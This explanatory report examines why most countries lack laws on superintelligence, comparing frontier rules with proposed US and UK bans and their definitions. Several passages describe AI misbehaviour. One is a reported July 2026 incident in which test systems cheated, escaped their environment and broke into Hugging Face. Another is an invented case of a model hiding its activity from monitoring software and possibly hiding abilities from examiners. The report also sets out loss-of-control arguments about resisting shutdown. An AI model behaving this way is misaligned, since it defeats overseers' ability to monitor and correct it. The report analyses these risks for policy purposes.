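# Why most countries have no law on superintelligence, and what that gap looks like

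## What superintelligence means and who could build it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that would exceed human ability across most intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it. Many of the largest AI organisations aim to reach human-level AI within the next decade, and researchers disagree about how far the technology will go beyond that level and how soon.

Governments have made many rules on AI, but few cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Searches up to early December 2026 found no law in force in any country that limits building superintelligence, though they could have missed a very recent statute or one that went unnoticed outside its own country.

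### Human-level AI, superintelligence and today's models

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine that would outdo people in every intellectual activity, and called it the last invention humans would ever need to make. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) recounts. His definition of superintelligence, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), covers any mind that thinks far better than people do in nearly every field that matters to them. It doesn't specify how such a mind works or whether it is conscious.

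Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means something less capable than superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses AGI for a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence for one that beats large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an example, the report imagines tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better than that group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. A system that performed at expert level in every field, and no higher, would fall between AGI and superintelligence. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, but the difference matters for law because a rule that applied at the human level would take effect well before one written for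 superintelligence.

Surpassing people in one field does not make an AI system superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues therefore exclude AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Today's frontier models are far broader, but their abilities are uneven. They already outdo people at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and in November 2026 a mathematician at the American developer Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, with the company's model Claude. But they can still fail at routine engineering. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update on how the company uses AI in its own research, AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work on a computer) succeeded at 79% of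 tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

Some researchers think the vocabulary is faulty. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that AGI is a flawed concept because people are not truly general either. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known critics of the industry's present methods, is a co-author. The paper proposes replacing AGI with the concept of an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. Its objection to generality as a measure therefore gives little reason to expect that machines will stay below human ability.

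Genewein and colleagues borrow the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages a system's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. On this measure, intelligence is a continuum, and AGI and superintelligence are regions of it with no exact border. Researchers can work with that, but a legislature that wants to ban something has to say where it begins. The bills now before the US Congress do so in their own wording.

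### Why some researchers fear loss of control, and why others doubt it

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The argument for expecting it is that developers train a system to score well on a measure that captures their wishes imperfectly, so the system may pursue the wrong goal. The makers of a weak system can retrain it or switch it off, but a system that plans better than its makers might foresee those steps and prevent them. The argument also depends on the premise that greater intelligence does not bring greater goodness. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that philosophers in the Kantian tradition have held the opposite view and that, despite some efforts, nobody has investigated the assumptions behind superintelligence in detail.

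Alex Sobel is the Labour MP behind the British bill to ban superintelligence. In a PoliticsHome opinion piece, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he writes that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself, and that nobody would control it. His main evidence is an incident in July 2026, when AI systems that OpenAI was testing looked for ways to cheat, escaped the test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is good evidence that a system can pursue a high score against its designers' wishes and do real damage in the process, but it is much weaker evidence for Sobel's larger claim, because nobody has a superintelligence on which to test it.

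By late 2025, campaigners who had once asked for a pause in AI development were asking for a prohibition, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). In November 2026, Mother Jones collected statements from several prominent figures in AI safety. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who was speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people, or of an overthrow of the government. Ajeya Cotra, of the research group METR, expected that AI systems emerging from a feedback loop of self-improvement could very easily overpower human civilisation. Mother Jones treats the six-month warning as an outlier, since most people in these circles expect such extreme risks in a few years. It also notes that the circle is small; Cotra and Christiano are married.

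Sceptics who take AI seriously raise several objections. Recent gains came with huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue. Developers mostly measure capability on simulated tests, and the effect on real work is harder to see. AI systems that are good at AI research may still not produce runaway growth. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether progress will run into the limits of present methods by the end of the decade or keep accelerating. These objections bear on when superintelligence might arrive and how much warning governments would have, but none shows that it is impossible.

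### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform to train a model. People write these numbers as powers of ten, so 10^26 operations is ten times as many as 10^25. One of the American bills sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. A modern AI chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so a single chip would need 10^10 seconds, or more than 300 years, to reach that threshold. Ten thousand such chips would need a million seconds, a little under twelve days. Real training runs use perhaps 40% of a chip's peak speed, so the same run would take about a month.

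Lawmakers like this number because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Meanwhile, better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance each year to about a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, a result that took 10^25 operations would take just over 10^24 two years later, and a model with the same ability would fall below the threshold.

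### Recursive self-improvement

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research. They write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. More capable AI can do more of this research, and the research can yield more capable AI. The *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute on 30 November 2026 describes this loop, and uses the term recursive self-improvement only when the process is fully automated and needs no human intervention. Many writers also use the term for partial automation. If AI systems build their own successors, people have fewer chances to notice and correct a fault, and so to keep control. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control.

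The most discussed figure of 2026 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. The report concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster.

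Data from other companies support a more cautious reading. At OpenAI, agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March, yet on a measure similar to METR's the company found only a small increase in its overall rate of progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on the writer Ramez Naam's website, reports that the length of task AI could complete 80% of the time was about nine minutes inside Google and about 16 inside OpenAI, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the research literature, likewise finds that systems can retain useful changes and sometimes improve how they make the next ones, but that no study has yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

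AI is therefore speeding up some AI research, but nobody outside the companies can measure precisely by how much. Nearly all of this work happens before a model's release, and as Mother Jones notes, groups such as METR get access only at the companies' discretion.

### Where the developers are

Most of the leading companies that could plausibly build a superintelligence are in the United States, and nearly all the rest are in China. Other countries matter because they supply chips or chipmaking machines, or host large data centres.

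| Place | Main developers at or near the frontier | Part in the supply of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | The largest concentration of AI data centres; Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips |
| China | Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI | The second-largest concentration of data centres; Huawei designs AI chips |
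| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London and an American parent | Mid-sized data centres |
| France | Mistral AI, some way behind the leaders | Mid-sized data centres, with larger ones planned |
| Taiwan | None | TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced chips |
| South Korea | National developers behind the leaders | SK Hynix and Samsung make the memory that AI chips need |
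| Netherlands | None | ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines for the most advanced chips |
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | None at the frontier | Very large data centres, open or under construction |

A state can regulate a developer because the company is based there, because its computers are there, or because it sells to residents. The United States and China can regulate on all three grounds. Taiwan and the Netherlands have no frontier developer to regulate, but they could in principle restrict the supply of advanced chips and chipmaking machines that every developer needs. Most other governments can only set conditions on sale and use within their borders, and those conditions would not apply to a company that trains a model abroad and keeps it for its own use.

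### What counts as a law

News reports often use "AI regulation" to describe very different documents. One kind is a statute, a law that a legislature passes, that binds companies and individuals, and that courts enforce. The European Union's AI Act is officially titled a "regulation", but it is a statute in this sense because the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it together.

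Delegated regulation consists of detailed rules that a ministry or agency makes under powers granted by a statute. These rules are as binding as the statute, but only within the limits the legislature set. For example, The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the American House bill would set a threshold of 10^25 operations in statute and let the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence adjust it every year.

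An executive order is a president's instruction to government agencies. It cannot by itself create a new crime or a new duty for private companies, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. An order can also oppose regulation. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out requiring a license before a new model is released, though it includes some national security measures.

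Codes of practice fall between binding law and purely voluntary guidance. They describe in practical terms how to behave well or how to meet a legal duty. The EU's code for general-purpose AI models is optional, but a company that signs and follows it can more easily show that it complies with the AI Act, which is legally binding.

A voluntary commitment, by contrast, is a promise that no court or regulator can enforce, and the main sanction for breaking it is embarrassment. The Trump administration has relied heavily on such promises. Under the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, for instance, companies made commitments on power supply, infrastructure costs and community investment. Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pledge created no binding safety regime for frontier models.

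A bill is a proposal for a statute and binds nobody. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the US bill in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced its House companion, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both remain in committee. To become law, a single text would have to pass both chambers and then receive the president's signature or win the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. If the bills have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to start again. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of the two Houses of Parliament have asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill, but the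 government has replied that a ban is not the right approach. A bill from an individual MP seldom passes without the government's help.

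## General AI rules, frontier rules and superintelligence rules

A binding law on AI may have no bearing on superintelligence. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has identified more than 930 AI policy initiatives across 70 jurisdictions, according to the Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*. Most of them aim to help the adopting country benefit from AI. To see which rules apply to superintelligence, it helps to divide those that restrict companies into general AI rules, frontier rules and superintelligence rules.

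A general AI rule applies when someone uses an AI system for a listed purpose, such as choosing between job applicants, granting loans or directing police patrols, regardless of how capable the system is. The rule may cover a simple scoring program, and it does not cover even the most capable model unless someone uses it for a listed purpose.

A frontier rule applies to a model because of its training compute or general capability, however the model is used. It typically requires the developer to publish safety plans, run tests or report incidents. The Atlantic Council finds that most AI rules in the United States concern particular uses, and that only those for the most powerful models have a compute threshold.

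A superintelligence rule limits AI development because a system could exceed human ability in all areas or overcome human control. So far, such rules exist only in bills.

One statute can contain more than one kind of rule. The EU's AI Act, for example, regulates both particular uses of AI and general-purpose models. It is therefore safer to classify a law provision by provision than by its title.

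### Four questions to ask of any law

1. What triggers it? The trigger may be a use, an amount of training compute, a capability that tests reveal or, in some bills, a research aim.
2. At what stage does it bind? The stages are training, internal deployment (the developer's own use of the model), release, and use by customers. A rule that starts at release never reaches a model that its developer keeps.
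3. Can a public body forbid the activity or stop it? A power to fine a company for failing to publish a document is much weaker than a power to order a halt.
4. Does it name loss of control or superhuman capability as the harm to prevent?

A rule counts as a superintelligence rule only if it includes a power to forbid or stop development, and the reason for using that power is the danger of superintelligence. California's frontier statute, SB 53, lists a model's "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the catastrophic risks it covers, but it is a frontier rule because it gives no official the power to halt training. A local council that refuses permission for a data centre may slow AI development, but its decision is not a superintelligence rule if the reason is noise.

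### An invented case: a company that automates its own research

Suppose a company spends January and February training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which takes about 100,000 modern AI chips. In March it puts the model to work on AI research. The model chooses experiments, writes the code and runs it, and by the summer it does most of the company's research. In May the company has the model rank applicants for an engineering job. In August staff discover that the model has been hiding some of its activity from the monitoring software. In October the company starts training a successor that the model largely designed. Throughout the year the company sells nothing and has no outside users, and investors pay for everything.

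We can apply three rules to this company, assuming each time that it is based where the rule applies. The hiring rule, which is invented, requires an employer that uses AI to screen applicants to test the system for discrimination and tell the applicants about it. The disclosure rule uses the terms of the statute reproduced in *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The ban follows ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drew up the bill that Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament.

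| Month | What happens | Hiring-discrimination rule | Disclosure rule with a 10^26 threshold | Development ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | The company trains the model | No duty | From the first day, the company must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report it | Training is a crime if its aim is to automate AI research |
| March | The model starts work on research | No duty | No further duty | The research is a crime, and each further day counts as a new offence |
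| May | The model ranks job applicants | The company must test for discrimination and tell the applicants | No further duty | No separate duty for hiring |
| August | Staff discover the hidden activity | No duty | The company must report it within 15 days if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Inspectors can test the model and the Home Secretary can suspend the work, as they could have done earlier |
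| October | Training of the successor begins | No duty | The same duties as in January | Training is a crime, as in January |

The hiring rule works exactly as intended. It protects the applicants in May, and it has no connection with the research.

Under the disclosure rule, the company's duties depend largely on who owns it. In AGORA's text, the heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. If the invented company belonged to a group of that size, it would have to publish and follow a safety framework that covered internal use. It would also have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An independent company with the same model and no revenue would have neither duty. It would still have to report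 the August incident, but the statute's fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to the large developers. Neither company would have to produce the report that SB 53 requires before a model's release, because the statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties.

The ban applies much earlier because ControlAI's draft forbids pursuing automated AI research, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to show that the model was superintelligent or close to it. Anyone who supplied the company's computing power would have to report a suspicion that the company was using it for this purpose, so officials might learn of the project during the first training run. Under the disclosure rule, they might hear nothing until the August incident.

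The draft has limits of its own. If the company trained an ordinary general-purpose model and only found out in March how good it was at research, the offence of automating research would begin in March. Research also falls outside the definition if a person approves its direction before each material stage, and the draft sets no standard for how careful that approval must be. The maximum fine for a company is £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, which makes it £18 million for a company without turnover. The directors of such a company would therefore have more to fear from the prison sentences, which run up to life.

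The American ban bill would forbid the January training run whatever its purpose. The Standard reports that, during an initial pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above 10^25 operations until a new department was fully staffed and had made safety rules. Companies would also need government authorisation to develop advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The British bill would also stop the invented company, but because of the company's research aim rather than the amount of compute it used.

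### Laws that are hard to place

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 mentions artificial general intelligence by name. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, writing for the research group LawAI, considered this provision among the most notable of the act's nearly two dozen on AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (AGORA, 2025) required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Its members, senior Pentagon officials and officers, are to make policy for the department's own use of very advanced AI, forecast which technologies could lead to general intelligence, and study what adversaries are doing. Their report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027.

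The committee must also consider whether people can override AI systems, which seems related to loss of control. But private developers don't have to do anything as a result, and the committee can't stop anyone's work. Section 1535 is a planning exercise for one department, not a general AI rule, a frontier rule or a superintelligence rule.

Export controls on chips, by contrast, give a government real power to obstruct development, because it can block exports. But they apply when hardware is sold across a border, and don't restrict what a company trains on chips it already owns. The Atlantic Council leaves chip controls out of its survey of AI regulation. It makes sense to do the same here unless a law ties the controls to superintelligence, because they otherwise regulate supply.

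Some American proposals tie chip export controls to rules on superintelligence or existential risk. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced on 25 March, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress had passed AI safeguards. A forum post, *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, adds that the bill would withhold advanced chips from countries without laws against existential risk from AI, among other protections. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* lists export controls among the means of preventing superintelligence abroad. Chip controls would help enforce such a ban, but without it they would restrict foreign buyers and leave developers at home free to continue.

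Export controls can also apply to the models themselves. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A government may therefore have more power over model releases than its AI statutes alone provide. Blocking access does not by itself stop a developer from using the model internally or training the next one.

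Rules on shutdown mechanisms come closest to the border between frontier and superintelligence rules. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill from a Democrat and a Republican, would require certain companies to be able to shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after determining that a serious incident, including a loss of control, had occurred. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. An appeal would not suspend the order.

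The bill thus covers loss of control and would give officials a strong power to act on it. But they could use that power only after an incident, and the actions the bill lists concern running systems and users' access, with no mention of training. As drafted, it is a frontier rule with emergency powers. It applies to companies that offer a system to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so the invented company would fall outside, although the Secretary could widen the definition by rule. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Lawyers could argue about whether that exclusion covers the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test and continued outside it.

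In Britain, ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a proposal that would create emergency shutdown powers and define superintelligence in law, perhaps for the first time anywhere. S. 2938, a US Senate bill, also defines superintelligence and loss of control, but it applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and aims to base regulation on tests, according to a summary on the website CongressDocket. Because a definition alone restricts nothing, each proposal would become a superintelligence rule only if officials could use it to prevent development as well as to test a finished system or switch it off.

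### Could a strong frontier rule do the same work?

The strongest objection to this classification is that a well-enforced frontier rule might make a superintelligence rule unnecessary. If officials could inspect every frontier model during development and order a halt when the tests looked bad, they could stop a dangerous system without deciding whether it was superintelligent. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* raises the difficulty of saying where superintelligence begins as a problem for the American ban. A frontier rule can also become stricter as evidence accumulates. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a first step that uses transparency to build the evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology.

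To work, the rule would first have to cover training and internal use, even if the developer had no revenue. Otherwise the hypothetical company could spend the year automating its research, and the rule wouldn't apply because nothing had been released.

The threshold would also have to fall as algorithms improve. At the recent rate of improvement, a rival could match the company's model a year later with about 7 × 10^25 operations and have no obligations under a 10^26 rule. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary. The statute requires a state department to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but the recommendations do not change the threshold by themselves.

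Testing is a harder condition to meet because officials would need their own access to unreleased models, and their tests would have to reveal a dangerous ability while people could still contain it. A model that hides its activity from its developer's monitors, as in the August incident, might also hide its abilities from an examiner. ControlAI's draft would let inspectors test a system without the company watching, and a frontier rule could include the same power. Companies would then find it harder to prepare a model for the test, but the model might still not show its full ability.

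Finally, someone would need the power to order a halt before any harm occurred, and the will to maintain it for years against commercial pressure. Disclosure rules like California's do not give anyone that power. A licensing rule could, and if no developer managed to show that its system was safe, the rule would have the same effect as a ban. Some supporters of prohibition don't ask for a permanent one. One of them, who wrote a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think-tank, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and widespread public consent. That position is close to strict licensing. The main difference is that officials could license a system once the evidence satisfied them, whereas the prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed and the public consented.

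## How a statute can define superintelligence

In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that American government documents would use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* remarks that he seemed unaware of the term's specific meaning. If agencies follow his instruction, a ban that left the term undefined might seem to cover even ordinary software such as a spam filter. A statute can avoid this by defining the term, since courts then apply that definition instead of the everyday meaning.

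Drafters have tried five approaches. They compare an AI system with people, ask whether it could defeat the state, measure training compute, list abilities they regard as steps towards superintelligence, or forbid a research aim. Most of the texts combine several approaches.

### Comparison with human ability

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence in the three weeks before they introduced their bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their short summary of 3 September 2026, defined it as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that someone could easily modify to reach that level. But a statement from Sanders's office that day, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, described systems that "surpass human intelligence".

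Under the introduced bill, a system must outperform people to count as superintelligence. The sponsors' release of 23 September, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses the wording "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, and an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), describe the bill's text in the same way. This wording drops "match" and replaces "a broad range" with "most". None of these accounts repeats the phrase about easy modification.

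The change removes AGI from this part of the definition. A system that only equalled people would have been illegal under the September summary, but would be legal under the introduced wording unless another part of the bill covered it.

The wording still leaves open which humans a system must outperform. *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Raus, 2026) uses the smartest people alive as the standard, while Genewein and colleagues use large groups of experts. "Most domains" also depends on how someone divides up human knowledge. Suppose officials list ten fields and find a system ahead of people in five, including mathematics, which is not most of them. If they then split mathematics into three branches and the system leads in all three, it is ahead in seven fields out of twelve and is now illegal.

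The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban, with technical advice from a board of experts, so they would probably draft the first such list. A court might have to decide whether they had drafted it correctly.

S. 2938, dated 29 September 2025 in Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, defines superintelligence by a comparison with humans and other conditions. Congress Docket summarises the definition as AI that can operate autonomously over the long term, outperform humans at cognitive tasks across domains, and potentially modify itself to get round human control. The Department of Energy would run tests, some of them classified, and developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. The bill uses its definition of superintelligence to direct research and advice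 to Congress, not to ban the systems that meet it.

### Power to defeat the state

Clause 3 of ControlAI's British draft defines superintelligence without mentioning intelligence. It covers an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities as they do their work. Those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

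This clause follows the feared harm more closely than a comparison with human ability does. A machine that outdid every living mathematician but could do nothing else would be legal, while a system with mediocre general knowledge and an extraordinary talent for breaking into military networks could count as a superintelligence. The clause doesn't make clear whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. "Circumvent" is also much weaker than "neutralise". A hacking system that the police couldn't stop might qualify if it could do enough damage to national security.

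Nobody can directly test whether a system could overthrow a government, because a full test would require it to attempt a coup. Inspectors could have the system attack a copy of a government network, but experts would then have to infer how it would perform against the real one. In a prosecution, the court would have to decide whether that inference was good enough.

The "kill switch" amendment, which ControlAI and Alex Sobel proposed for Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, defines superintelligence differently, as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would apparently need all three abilities. The definition names no authorities, and "international stability" has no obvious unit of measurement. If Parliament passed both texts as they stand, British law would have two definitions of superintelligence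 from the same campaign.

The American ban has a similar alternative test. The 3 September summary covered systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The release three weeks later dropped "undermining" and added the destruction of humanity. The first change usefully narrows the test, because a system for spreading political rumours might undermine a government without coming close to overthrowing it.

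### Training compute

No text defines superintelligence by compute alone. The American bills use compute to identify the "advanced" systems to which other duties apply. Stan reports that the initial pause in the Sanders–Casar bill covers systems at or above 10^25 operations. S. 2938 requires developers of systems above 10^26 operations to take part in its testing programme.

Developers can calculate how much computation they used to train a model, and officials can check the figure against the records of whoever supplied the chips. Two honest people are more likely to agree on this test than on any of the others. But the amount of computation is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

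The bills differ on who could change the threshold. S. 2938 would let the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The House ban would let the head of the new department adjust its threshold every year. Requiring congressional approval better protects companies from arbitrary changes, but approval could take longer than a generation of models lasts.

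ControlAI's draft calls compute a "precursor resource" and defines it as the capacity to perform operations on chips built for AI, without setting a numerical threshold. Officials would therefore count hardware as well as training runs. Designated suppliers would report their total capacity and any customer whose share exceeded a set proportion. Officials could use these figures to detect a large project before anyone had trained a model, but the figures alone would not make the project illegal.

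### Precursor abilities and research aims

A precursor is something the law treats as a step towards superintelligence. ControlAI's draft names four "precursor skills": breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring enough money to buy staff or infrastructure, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons or armed robots. A system has one of these skills only if it can act "independently", with no meaningful human direction of the important steps. An agent that carries out a whole break-in therefore has the hacking skill, but a chatbot that explains a hacking technique to a criminal does not.

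Under the draft, developers would have to take precautions against "material" improvements in these skills, and deliberately working to produce one would count as helping to develop superintelligence. An improvement is material if a person with relevant expertise would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's capacity. The Home Secretary could prescribe tests and thresholds as evidence, though not conclusive evidence.

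The draft gives no baseline for this comparison. If the baseline is the model's own state before training, when it has no skills, companies could hardly train another general-purpose model, because even one that only matched last year's models at hacking would have improved enormously. That same model would show no improvement over the state of the art, so if that is the baseline, companies could keep building models at today's level and the draft would stop only further progress.

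The American bill makes it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even internally, a system that has any one of six listed traits, whether or not the trait has improved. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill's definition of such a trait, a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions.

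In ControlAI's draft, the ban on automated AI research depends on the aim of the research. Clause 6 calls such research a "precursor accelerant" and defines it by the objective of enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". The objective can cover choosing hypotheses, designing training methods, generating data, changing the feedback a model learns from, and designing chips. To prove this objective, investigators would look at research plans, budgets, internal messages and records of human approval.

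A company could try to avoid the law by describing its project as ordinary software engineering or by exploiting the draft's loose standard for human approval. An American-style capacity test would be harder to evade through paperwork. In November 2026 Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, and when an interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the existing bill. According to Reason, that bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

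### Testing the definitions on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the same day Sanders and Casar published the "match or exceed" wording. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

Astra also received two scores that day on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that presents the problem, passes on the model's moves and manages its record of earlier steps. The lower score came from a standard harness that ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models, and the higher one from a harness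 that used OpenAI's own features for managing that record.

If a regulation treated 95% on ARC-AGI-3 as matching human performance, Astra would be illegal with one harness and legal with the other, although the model was the same. ARC Prize regards 62.7% as the fairer comparison between models. A prosecutor could reply that the bill applies to AI "systems", and that a system includes the software a company wraps around its model. The September summary's wording on easy modifications would have strengthened the prosecutor's case, because changing the harness is easy. Without that wording, the question is less settled.

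The scores would be less useful under the wording as introduced. People can solve every environment, so even a perfect score would do little to show that Astra exceeded them, and puzzle environments are only one domain. ARC Prize itself does not claim that Astra is AGI.

| Definition | Evidence needed | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains (September summary) | Scores in many fields, and a decision on which harness counts | Arguable, since one score is almost perfect and the other well short |
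| Exceeds people across most domains (introduced US bill) | Scores above human level in most of an agreed list of fields | Neither score shows it |
| Can defeat the British authorities (ControlAI's draft) | Security tests, and expert judgement of what they imply | The puzzle scores have almost no bearing |
| Training compute above 10^25 or 10^26 operations | OpenAI's training records | The answer is the same with either harness |
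| Has one precursor trait (introduced US bill) | A demonstration of that trait | Illegal if the sponsors' account of today's models is true of Astra |
| Serves a project to automate AI research (ControlAI's draft) | OpenAI's plans and records of human approval | Depends on the project more than on the model |

Raus objects that no technical, scientific or legal definition can determine when a model has become superintelligent. The two Astra scores support his objection to definitions that compare models with human ability. The objection is weaker against definitions based on compute thresholds or research aims, which officials can apply without deciding how intelligent anything is. A regulation could also specify the test harness, which would make the result predictable but give companies a reason to keep their scores low on that harness.

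### The objection that the definitions cover too much

Reason argues that the American bill would outlaw AI that companies already use, citing the sponsors' press release. The sponsors wrote that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill's definition lists both traits, and a system needs only one to meet it. People could argue about whether the doubling of progress that METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill does not qualify "automate" in that way.

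The bill's text strongly supports the argument, though some of the breadth is deliberate. In their release, the sponsors promise an immediate halt to certain dangerous capabilities, including the capacity of AI to develop new AI in place of humans. Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of medical breakthroughs. But the quoted words set no minimum. Programs that search automatically for better training settings have automated a small part of AI research for years, and a poker program that bluffs deceives people. If the sponsors don't mean to ban these, the bill needs a threshold or an exception.

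Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, accepts much of the sponsors' case. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. He still opposed the September proposal because he thought its permanent ban went too far.

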